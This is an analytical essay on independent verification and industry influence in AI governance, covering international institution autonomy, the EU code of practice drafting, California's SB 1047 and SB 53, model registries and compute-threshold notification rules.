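To measure autonomy, he surveyed senior officials and got answers from all 54 institutions. He asked whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the governing body's agenda, how that body usually decides, and whether its members have equal votes. He then added the share of contributions from non-state actors and the share of income the institution earned itself. The combined scale runs from 0 to 6. He built a matching scale from the institutions' written rules.

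The two scales are essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. In the 2017 article, which used slightly different measures, the correlation was 0.35, still not statistically significant. The table gives the book's main estimates. Each row shows where an institution starting at the median would end up if the relationships were causal.

| Change | Outcome | Estimated rise | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
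| Autonomy in practice, up one standard deviation | Performance | 0.73 | 74th percentile |
| Autonomy in written rules, up one standard deviation | Performance | 0.03 | 52nd percentile |
| Alliances with outside partners, up one standard deviation | Autonomy in practice | 0.49 | 78th percentile |
| Institution designs policy interventions | Autonomy in practice | 1.23 | 96th percentile |
| Institution carries out field operations | Autonomy in practice | 1.12 | 95th percentile |
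| Institution allocates resources | Autonomy in practice | 0.51 | 78th percentile |

Lall explains the last three rows by the difficulty of monitoring such work. Governments can easily follow a negotiation they attend, but they cannot see everything that staff do in the field, and they may lack the knowledge to judge it. Alliances help because partners such as charities, companies and research bodies benefit from the institution's success, so they provide money and expertise and lobby governments that interfere.

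His comparison of the FAO with the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid, shows how this works. Both were designed to have considerable autonomy. At the FAO, committees of government delegates took over proposing policies, a job the constitution gives to the director-general. Of the FAO's partnerships, 58% were purely symbolic. The WFP had about 1,250 non-governmental partners, all of which helped to distribute food. During the Cold War, it approved projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies despite informal American opposition. In most of these cases, the United States did not block consensus because it expected to lose a vote.

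These results suggest that autonomy improves performance but don't prove it, because donors may give more freedom to institutions that already perform well. When Lall used a statistical method meant to separate the two directions of causation, the estimated effect of autonomy on performance rose to 0.95, but he acknowledges that this cannot fully establish causation. The measure of autonomy also relies on officials' reports about their own institutions.

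The bigger difficulty is that Lall's 54 institutions include neither the IAEA nor the OPCW. About a quarter of them monitor compliance in some form, which Lall classifies as a task that states can easily observe. His example is the International Labour Organization, which requires governments to report on the conventions they have ratified. Monitoring is associated with lower autonomy, but the estimate (−0.37, standard error 0.29) is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

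Testing an advanced AI model takes far more specialised knowledge than collecting reports, so most governments could not follow an AI verifier's work closely. By Lall's reasoning, this should protect the verifier from its weaker members. It would do the least against powerful members such as the United States, China and Britain, which employ experts who could follow the work.

### When the allies are the firms being checked

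Lall defines autonomy as freedom from interference by states. He leaves out other actors because they usually have no formal seat and can only lobby. This definition is sensible for a food agency, but an AI verifier also has to be independent of the firms it checks.

The definition of autonomy affects the numbers. If AI developers raised their share of contributions to a verifier from nothing to 60%, and nothing else changed, the verifier would gain 0.6 points of autonomy on Lall's scale. His main estimate would then predict a rise of about 0.4 in its performance score. That is hard to believe, because the money would make the verifier less dependent on governments but more dependent on the firms it inspects.

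In the 2017 article, Lall writes that partners will protect an institution if they cooperate with it on something substantial, want similar things and have resources it lacks. AI developers easily meet the first and third conditions, since a verifier would need their models, staff and computing power, and they are very rich. Chatham House reports that Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, less than the major developers spend in a week.

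A developer and international inspectors have similar interests only in some cases. The developer would gladly help inspectors resist a foreign government that wanted to use a visit to steal trade secrets, and it might also support them against a government shielding a rival firm. But it has no reason to help when the evidence concerns its own undeclared training run, so inspectors would lose its support when they needed it. The developer's home state may be just as eager to hide that evidence.

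Universities, insurers, trade unions and companies that buy AI services would be safer allies because an honest finding against a developer usually does them little harm. Lall also finds that alliances with several types of partner protect autonomy better. But these groups have less money than the developers and cannot supply the training logs, so a verifier would still need the developers' cooperation for its evidence. It should therefore try not to depend on them for its budget and political support as well.

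### Who can contest a finding

Even an independent verifier can be wrong. Recourse, the power to challenge a finding, protects against mistakes and inspectors who serve another government's interests.

At an AI safety hackathon in 2026, a team coded 128 arms control agreements for access (the authority to inspect), recourse, and burden (the weight of reporting and other duties). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Two-party agreements tended to combine strong inspection powers with heavy duties. Agreements with many members offered more consultation but weaker inspection.

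This is hackathon work, and its findings are preliminary. The link between access and burden is partly true by definition, because one party's right to inspect is another party's duty to admit inspectors. The lag in recourse is more informative, but it may have an innocent explanation. Two equal powers that inspect each other can respond in kind to an unfair accusation, so they have less need for a formal appeal.

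The coding also records only whether a mechanism exists, not whom it applies to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild by this method, although its inspection duties fall almost entirely on one group of members. An AI treaty could have an excellent appeals procedure on paper and still exempt the countries that matter most.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, finds a similar weakness using a different method. He rated six arrangements for governing AI, or proposed as models for it, on six criteria. Public justification of decisions, and the ability of the people affected to challenge, review and override them, were rated as strained more consistently than the ability to correct AI systems or the resilience of the institutions. Rost did all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. His example of criminal sentencing software suggests that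 ordinary measures can sometimes fix the problem, such as giving defendants a right to see how the software works and to contest its results.

### Do informal bodies avoid the problem?

If powerful states can steer formal organisations so easily, governments might do better with less formal ones. *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude, 2020) makes a general case for "low-cost institutions", which are easy for members to create, run, change and leave. These include informal groups of governments, networks of regulators and partnerships with private bodies.

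*Low-Cost Institutions*, published by E-International Relations, reports that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations grew from 27 to 72 over three decades, and the number of networks of officials from different governments grew from 25 to 141. Meanwhile, the number of new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN fell from about 35 in each decade between 1950 and 2000 to 20 between 2000 and 2010.

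Abbott and Faude argue that informal bodies can act quickly, adapt to new problems and bypass members who block agreement. When national leaders distrust each other, lower-level officials may still cooperate quietly on technical matters. This seems relevant to AI, where an informal network of testing institutes could start work years before a treaty organisation.

Abbott and Faude concede that low-cost institutions cannot adopt binding rules or carry out strong monitoring and enforcement. They also concede that such institutions are a poor choice where members disagree about who should gain, have reasons to cheat and could hide it. These conditions all apply to limits on advanced AI, so by Abbott and Faude's reasoning, a treaty body would suit the hardest verification tasks better. However, an informal body may be all that governments can agree on.

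Charles Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, gives a less flattering explanation for the growth of informal organisations. By his broader count, they rose from 31 in 1975 to 179 in 2005, about a third of all intergovernmental organisations. He argues that if governments chose informality because it suited the problem, bodies that deal with the same problem should be similarly formal. But regional bodies on money laundering differ in how formal they are, as do those on banking.

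Roger instead explains the choice of informal bodies through domestic politics. Officials who run foreign policy may prefer an informal body because it leaves them free of outside control, and politicians may use one to get around domestic opponents. If governments disagree about the form, the powerful ones are more likely to get their way. His statistical analysis of organisations created between 1950 and 2005 supports this explanation, although the nature of the problem also matters to some extent.

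Abbott and Faude agree with Roger that informal bodies give executives more power relative to legislatures, and that officials favour them partly for this reason. Abbott and Faude see this mainly as a way to keep cooperation going, while Roger expects it to produce institutions that don't fit the problem. Roger's worry seems stronger for verification. A legislature is one of the few bodies that can force an executive to explain why it ignored an adverse finding, and under an informal arrangement, the legislature may never learn of the finding.

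Randall Stone, a political scientist who has studied informal power in international organisations, partly defends such influence. As Lall summarises his argument, powerful states follow the formal rules in ordinary times, and in return weaker members tolerate informal influence when an important interest of a powerful state is affected. This tolerance is needed to keep powerful states inside, and weaker members may well gain more from participating than they lose from occasional interference.

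Lall thinks that interference is more common, less predictable and more resented than this. The FAO supports his view. The World Bank fits Stone's better, since it has the highest average performance score of the 54 institutions despite the American veto over major decisions. (It also earns much of its own income, which Lall counts as a source of autonomy.)

Exceptions for powerful states do more harm to a verifier than to a development bank. A bank that bends its rules for a few favoured borrowers can still do useful work elsewhere, but a verifier's most important cases are those in which a powerful state has something to hide. A verifier that works well except when the United States or China objects fails at the task for which most members joined.

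### Who sets the agenda in AI bodies

Several governments' AI security institutes work together in an international network. The United States convened its first meeting in November 2024 and became its first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a founding member. The network has no treaty and issues no binding findings, so members gain influence by chairing meetings, choosing what to test and having access to models. This favours the American and British institutes, which have testing agreements with leading developers.

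In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Earlier that year, Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name suits an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety, but this doesn't prove that Washington asked for the change, and the new name doesn't necessarily mean weaker tests.

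The UN bodies are open to far more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appoints the experts on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and in February 2026 it approved the first group despite American objections. A powerful state could not veto the panel, which is an advantage over deciding by consensus. But the panel summarises existing research without prescribing policy, does not cover military AI, and has no right to inspect anything. The Dialogue lets governments raise complaints but gives them no way to obtain a ruling.

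Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing member will accept. It also argues that the United States currently has no incentive to bind its AI industry internationally, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models. The incident channel the two governments have discussed would not change this, since it requires neither to admit inspectors. Many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and prioritize getting it, so they have reason to be careful about whom they accuse.

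For now, a country outside the leading group can contest a finding mainly when it can repeat the test. In 2025 the American institute evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. China had no forum within the network to dispute this, but DeepSeek had published the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power could rerun the tests. The leading American developers keep the weights of their most advanced models private, so a government that doubted a favourable finding about one of those models would have to ask the developer or Washington for access to check it.

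## How AI firms shape the rules they are checked against

Before anyone checks an AI developer, governments have to decide what it must do and how large a model must be before the duty applies. Firms take part in both decisions, and if they get a threshold set in their favor, later checks will not reveal it. But regulators also need information from firms, so the same consultation can both improve a rule and weaken it.

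### What insiders say about industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, mostly with Americans working in government, research and advocacy. They showed the interviewees a table of channels through which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and information management, which usually means withholding information, in 9. The status of technical experts and executives came up in 7, the media also in 7, and donations and gifts in only 4.

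Agenda-setting means influencing which questions officials discuss and which solutions they consider. A company might run a workshop for policymakers on the main risks of AI, or publish its own safety policy, hoping regulators will use it as a template. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they have more data than anyone else. For example, a developer that persuades officials to adopt its method of counting training operations may not need to argue about where the threshold is set.

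Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none, rather than heavy rules that keep out competitors. One described attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and to widen its exemption for open-source models. Only three discussed effects on competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The counts show how many people considered a channel important, not how much it changed any rule. The table of channels may also have prompted some answers. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random or approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured. Interviews are still useful because private dinners and unrecorded meetings leave little other evidence.

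### What firms put in writing

American federal agencies generally have to invite and consider written comments on the rules they propose, and these comments leave a public record. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If firms were overwhelming regulators with technical literature, their comments should have cited more of it than comments from others did.

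In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

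Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control over what regulators know. That seems right, but citations are a poor measure of a developer's main advantage, which is information nobody else has. For example, a developer may claim without citing anything that an outside test would delay a release by three months, and the agency may have no way to check. The study also can't show whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals have not yet led to rules.

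Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so firms may leave legal arguments to their associations. Firms can also lobby officials directly and testify in Congress. The comments and interviews together suggest that most of industry's influence probably comes through less public channels.

### Who had access to the European code

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, were added late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that this left them underspecified. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and a developer that follows it can show fairly easily that it complies with the Act, so whoever influenced the code also influenced much of the rule.

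In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, with feedback from about 1,000 participants. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission released the final text on 10 July 2025.

AI developers attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, says that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could join working groups and crowded plenary meetings, but they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Sources told the campaigners that these organisations never received the minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when,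 according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

Access may have narrowed further near the end of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) allege that the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission director and knows the institution well, but the article is an opinion piece and provides no documents to support the allegation.

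The European Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesman said all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), which lists the provider workshops separately from the working groups.

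A better defence of the workshops is that developers have to carry out the code's duties. Google also complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. But these points would not justify withholding the minutes, which would at least have let other participants answer the developers' arguments.

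Critics also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had agreed to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). Insiders told campaigners that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A slanted summary could influence drafters who never read the original comments, but nobody has shown that these consultants wrote one.

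### What changed between the drafts

The firms' clearest success was over how the GPAI Code of Practice treats discrimination. The code's second draft separated systemic risks, which developers had to assess, from other risks, which they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the optional group, and the third draft moved it there. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights.

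The third draft also weakened disclosure and copyright duties. Developers had previously committed to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, but the new draft only encouraged this, according to COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for wider public access to knowledge. Earlier drafts had also told developers to run copyright checks on datasets they got from others, while the third draft asked them to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

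The firms had less success with outside assessment. The second draft would have required developers to give external evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support, and "non-restrictive" access to models. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that this went far beyond current practice. The third draft made it harder than the second for developers to exempt themselves from independent assessment, although the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, judged the third draft considerably weaker overall than the first.

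*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional. It argued that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing, that there are few qualified assessors, and that no standards exist for judging them. The think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, exempting developers only if they had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor.

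The final code is much closer to the think tank's position. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), it requires independent external evaluators unless a model has been shown to be comparably safe or the developer cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. These exemptions could still cover many models if developers interpret them broadly and the Commission does not challenge them.

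The second lobby paper also asked for the assessment of harmful manipulation to be optional. The final code kept it among the four risks that every signatory with a model in the highest-risk class must assess. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, so the code restored some of what the third draft had removed.

The final code looks like weak capture at most, given what the firms failed to get. On discrimination, the third draft moved away from the Act's stated purpose, and the lobby papers show that Google and Microsoft wanted the change. It is less certain that they caused it. The experts may have been persuaded that discrimination depends mainly on how somebody uses a model, which is a reasonable argument despite Google's interest in it. The public is probably better off with this code than with none.

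### The threat not to sign

Because the code is voluntary, firms could also threaten to reject it. Meta said in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some European officials had come to measure the code's success by whether large American firms signed it, which gave those firms leverage. The US government's mission to the EU added to the pressure by sending the Commission a letter opposing the code.

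Meta refused to sign the code in July, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Nemitz and Oueslati note that the Commission could have given the code general validity without any signatures. Developers would then have had to follow it or prove that they met the Act's requirements some other way.

Mistakes in such a code can also be hard to correct. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to excuse developers in some circumstances from recording energy use that the AI Act requires them to document. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. In February 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. If officials can only accept or reject a whole text, they will probably tolerate a few provisions that fall short of the law.

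### Technical standards

Standards bodies settle much of the detail that a code leaves open. They are private organisations in which experts, many of them from industry, agree on technical specifications. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard that accepts an easy test can therefore weaken a strict law in practice.

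Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that firms have more money and staff for standards work than other participants, and that they may be over-represented. One suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the standards. This is weak evidence, and standards are often late for ordinary reasons. Attendance lists and records of who proposed or blocked each clause would be much stronger evidence. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman is examining how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when AI standards are developed.

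### A costly bill and a cheaper law in California

California's legislature passed two bills on the same problem about a year apart, which allows a rare comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the other, SB 53, in September 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | 10^26 FLOP, with most duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
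| Main duties | Safety plan and the ability to shut the model down before training; reasonable care to prevent severe harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for repeat violations, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

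For a model that cost $500 million in computing power to train, the maximum fine under SB 1047 would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, so developers have much less reason to capture whoever enforces it. But the cap may be this low partly because firms had already fought off the larger fines. A regime can look resistant to capture because firms weakened it while legislators were writing it.

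OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

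Newsom then asked a group of academic experts for advice. In their 2025 report, they favoured more disclosure but also saw value in outside evaluation. Shortly before passing SB 53, legislators removed its provision for audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and OpenAI and Meta welcomed it once Newsom had signed it, but several trade associations opposed even this law.

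### Why some firms accepted the cheaper law

SB 53 may have been harmless to the largest AI developers, which had already published safety frameworks. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to copy what they already do. They then avoid new spending, while competitors have to catch up. Comparing the documents that each developer published before and after the law would test this. The law changed little for them if only the titles and dates are different, but it did more than record existing practice if developers began to run new tests or delay releases.

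Firms may also have thought that a law without mandatory audits was better. Nobody knew in 2024 exactly what an audit of a frontier model should contain, so requiring one might have produced expensive paperwork. A firm that believed this should become more willing to accept audits as testing methods improve. Internal assessments written before the political fight would be good evidence that a firm held this view, especially if they criticised SB 1047 for missing dangers and not just for its cost.

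A third explanation is that firms accepted SB 53 to head off a stricter law. Internal memos would show this most directly, but outsiders rarely see them. Public behaviour can also be evidence. A firm with this motive would support disclosure while a stricter bill had a chance of passing, lose interest once that threat was gone, and cite the mild law as a reason for other governments to do no more. New York's governor agreed to sign her state's frontier AI bill in December 2025 after legislators accepted changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut its maximum fines. This shows how a mild law can limit what other states adopt, but not that any firm planned this when it accepted SB 53.

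The explanations can all be true, and which ones apply probably differs by firm. Anthropic gave the costlier bill qualified support, which makes its claim to favour regulation more believable. OpenAI and Meta opposed that bill and praised SB 53 only after it became law, so they may merely have found it tolerable.

### When firms ask for rules

Firms sometimes improve the rules that apply to them. The paper on the third European draft objected that developers would have to submit a detailed assessment four weeks after first notifying the authorities, often before they had finished training the model. It argued that such an assessment would be incomplete and misleading. A regulator who had never trained a large model might easily miss this problem. The same paper also proposed making outside assessment voluntary, so officials had to judge each request separately. They can do this only if they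 have enough technical staff of their own.

Firms also do not always want the same thing. Google and Microsoft coordinated their wording on discrimination but disagreed with Meta about signing the code. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. Yet two interviewees told Wei and colleagues that Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former French official, had lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have helped the company. Competing developers can expose weak arguments, but they are less likely to do so when they would all benefit from the same higher threshold.

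In 2026 several developers asked governments for binding rules, which suggests that firms do not always want as little regulation as possible. Some of their leaders are probably worried about what they are building. But binding rules may require very little, and Wei and colleagues note that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A firm's comments on the text of a bill are therefore better evidence of its position than a general request for regulation. A developer that defends independent checks and large fines when legislators are about to remove them is accepting a real burden.

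## Model registries and training-run notification

Most AI laws first require developers to hand over information. A model registry collects it around the time of release, while a training-run notification covers the training and may come before training starts. The table compares four legal duties with a voluntary scheme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies.

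| Instrument | Who files, and when | Who reads it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filings | Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion, within 10 days of launch; chatbot developers, before launch | The Cyberspace Administration of China; the public sees short entries | A chatbot cannot launch without approval |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers, before sale; public authorities, before use | The public, apart from a closed section | Nothing further, since the main duties apply anyway |
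| US notification, 2023–2025 | Companies training or planning a model above 10^26 FLOP, on an ongoing basis | The Commerce Department | Possible follow-up questions |
| EU notification | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks | The European Commission | Duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting |
| OECD reporting framework | Any AI organisation that volunteers | The public | Nothing |

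### A deliberately minimal registry

In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed a national registry with as few requirements as possible. A developer would register each new frontier model before releasing it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would give the model's size, the computing power and data used in training, the hardware, the security measures and the results of the developer's own tests. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a safety standard to register. McKernon and colleagues wanted the registration threshold set just above the most capable existing models, so developers would have nothing to file at first.

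The proposed penalties are heavier than the burden of registering. A developer that failed to register would pay a share of its annual turnover, and governments could also fine businesses that used unregistered models. A phone maker, for instance, would then insist on proof of registration before building a model into its phones, so enforcement would not depend on one small office alone. But customers could look up only whether a model had an entry. The rest of the registry would be confidential, so they couldn't tell whether the entry was accurate.

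There are sound reasons to keep a registry private, such as preventing saboteurs from learning where a developer keeps its hardware. McKernon and colleagues also argue that a private registry is easier to set up, because it attracts less public scrutiny and less opposition from developers. But the lack of scrutiny would also help a developer with something to hide, because rivals and academics could not check its entry for errors.

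The registry's proponents think it could support rules such as licensing, audits and compulsory off switches, though they insist it is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Once a law uses registry entries to decide which models need an audit, the registry is as exposed to capture as any other light notification requirement that triggers expensive duties.

McKernon and colleagues also suggest that countries recognise each other's registrations, so that developers don't have to file the same details many times. This would also let a developer's home state decide how much other countries learned. If one government accepted entries with little detail from its own firms, every country that recognised its registry would have to accept them too.

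### China's filings

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis called China's algorithm registry the earliest and most comprehensive. Rules announced in 2021 cover algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Companies must file their name, the field in which they use the algorithm and a self-assessment. The government first intended the rules for the recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media. Later rules added software that generates images, speech or text, and then generative AI services such as chatbots.

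"Filing" a chatbot requires the developer to pass a safety assessment before offering the service to the public. A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers that testers sample must be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services.

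Convergence Analysis sees the registry mainly as a tool for keeping algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social goals. Officials can check political compliance unusually well, because anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about the Tiananmen Square killings and read the answer. It would be much harder for them to confirm what data and how much computing power the developer used. The system is therefore strict about political content, which the state most wants to control, but officials probably take the developer's word for much of the rest.

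China's political control over filings isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's test, because the government openly wrote it into the rules. It would become a problem if an international registry accepted national filings, because other countries would receive entries that Chinese officials had designed to establish political reliability. Those entries might contain little information about whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

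### The European database and its closed section

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Convergence Analysis described it as mainly a contact directory. Providers write their own entries, and the Act's heavier duties apply whether or not anyone reads those entries. Public authorities that use these systems generally have to register too, so the database covers some government uses of AI. New York City has kept a similar list of its agencies' algorithmic tools since a mayoral order in 2019.

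The public can't see everything. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section, with less information in their entries. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, go into national registers. Secrecy is reasonable where a public entry would help criminals avoid the police. The Commission and national supervisors, usually data protection regulators legally independent of the police, can still read the secure section. But a journalist or an asylum seeker's lawyer can't use it to find out that a system exists, which makes the authorities' use of that system harder to challenge.

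Under the EU AI Act, providers can decide that a system used in a high-risk area performs only a minor task and is therefore exempt from the main duties. The Act as passed required them to register that decision, creating a public record that others could question. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would reduce this registration burden.

The same package postponed the underlying duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Few companies are likely to have reason to register before those dates.

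### The American duty and its repeal

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to report their security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The threshold for models trained mainly on genetic sequences was 10^23 FLOP, because of fears about biological weapons.

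In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers describe current and upcoming training runs only to governments, and share information about risks more widely. Three of them worked on the paper while at Google DeepMind, a developer that would have to file such reports. The paper calls for the reports to go to officials who can protect secrets, understand the material and act on it, and who are independent enough to act impartially. Independence is probably the hardest of these to secure by law. If only one government reads the reports, and it sees the developer as a national asset, nobody else can tell whether its officials ignored a worrying report.

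No existing model exceeded 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order, so at first companies mainly had to report plans. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. It never finalized the rule. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, which ended the reporting duty.

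The repeal suited firms that disliked the duty, but this doesn't prove that they caused it. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal the order. Critics also objected that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies.

A duty that rests on a president's order is easy to end. A developer that disliked the US duty could wait for the next election instead of falsifying a report or winning over an official at the Commerce Department. The EU's duty is harder to end because the European Parliament and the member governments would have to amend the law that contains it.

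### Notifying the European Commission

The European duty has a lower threshold and more serious consequences. *Article 52* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's official online copy, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before they begin a large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training, so notice can be due before training starts. But the two weeks run from when the developer knew, and only its internal documents are likely to show when that was.

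A model above the threshold counts as one with "systemic risk" unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it can't rely on its safety measures, because reducing a risk doesn't show that the model never posed one. Its duties continue unless and until the Commission accepts its argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. After six months, a developer with new reasons may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

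This gives developers fairly strong recourse. Outsiders have much less, because Article 52 contains no procedure for objecting when the Commission accepts a weak argument, although the scientific panel could issue an alert. Developers may also contest more often, because a model just above 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leading models as they improve, and its developer can truthfully say so. The Commission can respond by raising the threshold. If it doesn't, it will settle more and more cases in private correspondence with the firms.

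### Staying under the threshold

Suppose a developer uses 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data (training text written by another model), and 3 × 10^24 for post-training, the later stages that improve the model's reasoning and behaviour.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Everything except synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
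| Everything except post-training | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Post-training as a separate model | 8.5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 | No, for either |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, closed the most obvious of these routes. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, later development by the same company counts as part of the same model, as does the computing used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. The developer therefore owes a notice, and a count that left out post-training would be false.

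The developer could still avoid notification by involving another company. Suppose an independent firm does the post-training and reduces it to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third of the developer's 8.5 × 10^24. The Commission generally treats a firm that modifies a model as the new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing. Neither company would then expect to notify anyone, although the finished model took 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP. If the second firm works on the developer's behalf, however, everything counts as one model and a notice is due. A verifier would have to ask for the contract between the companies to determine which case applies.

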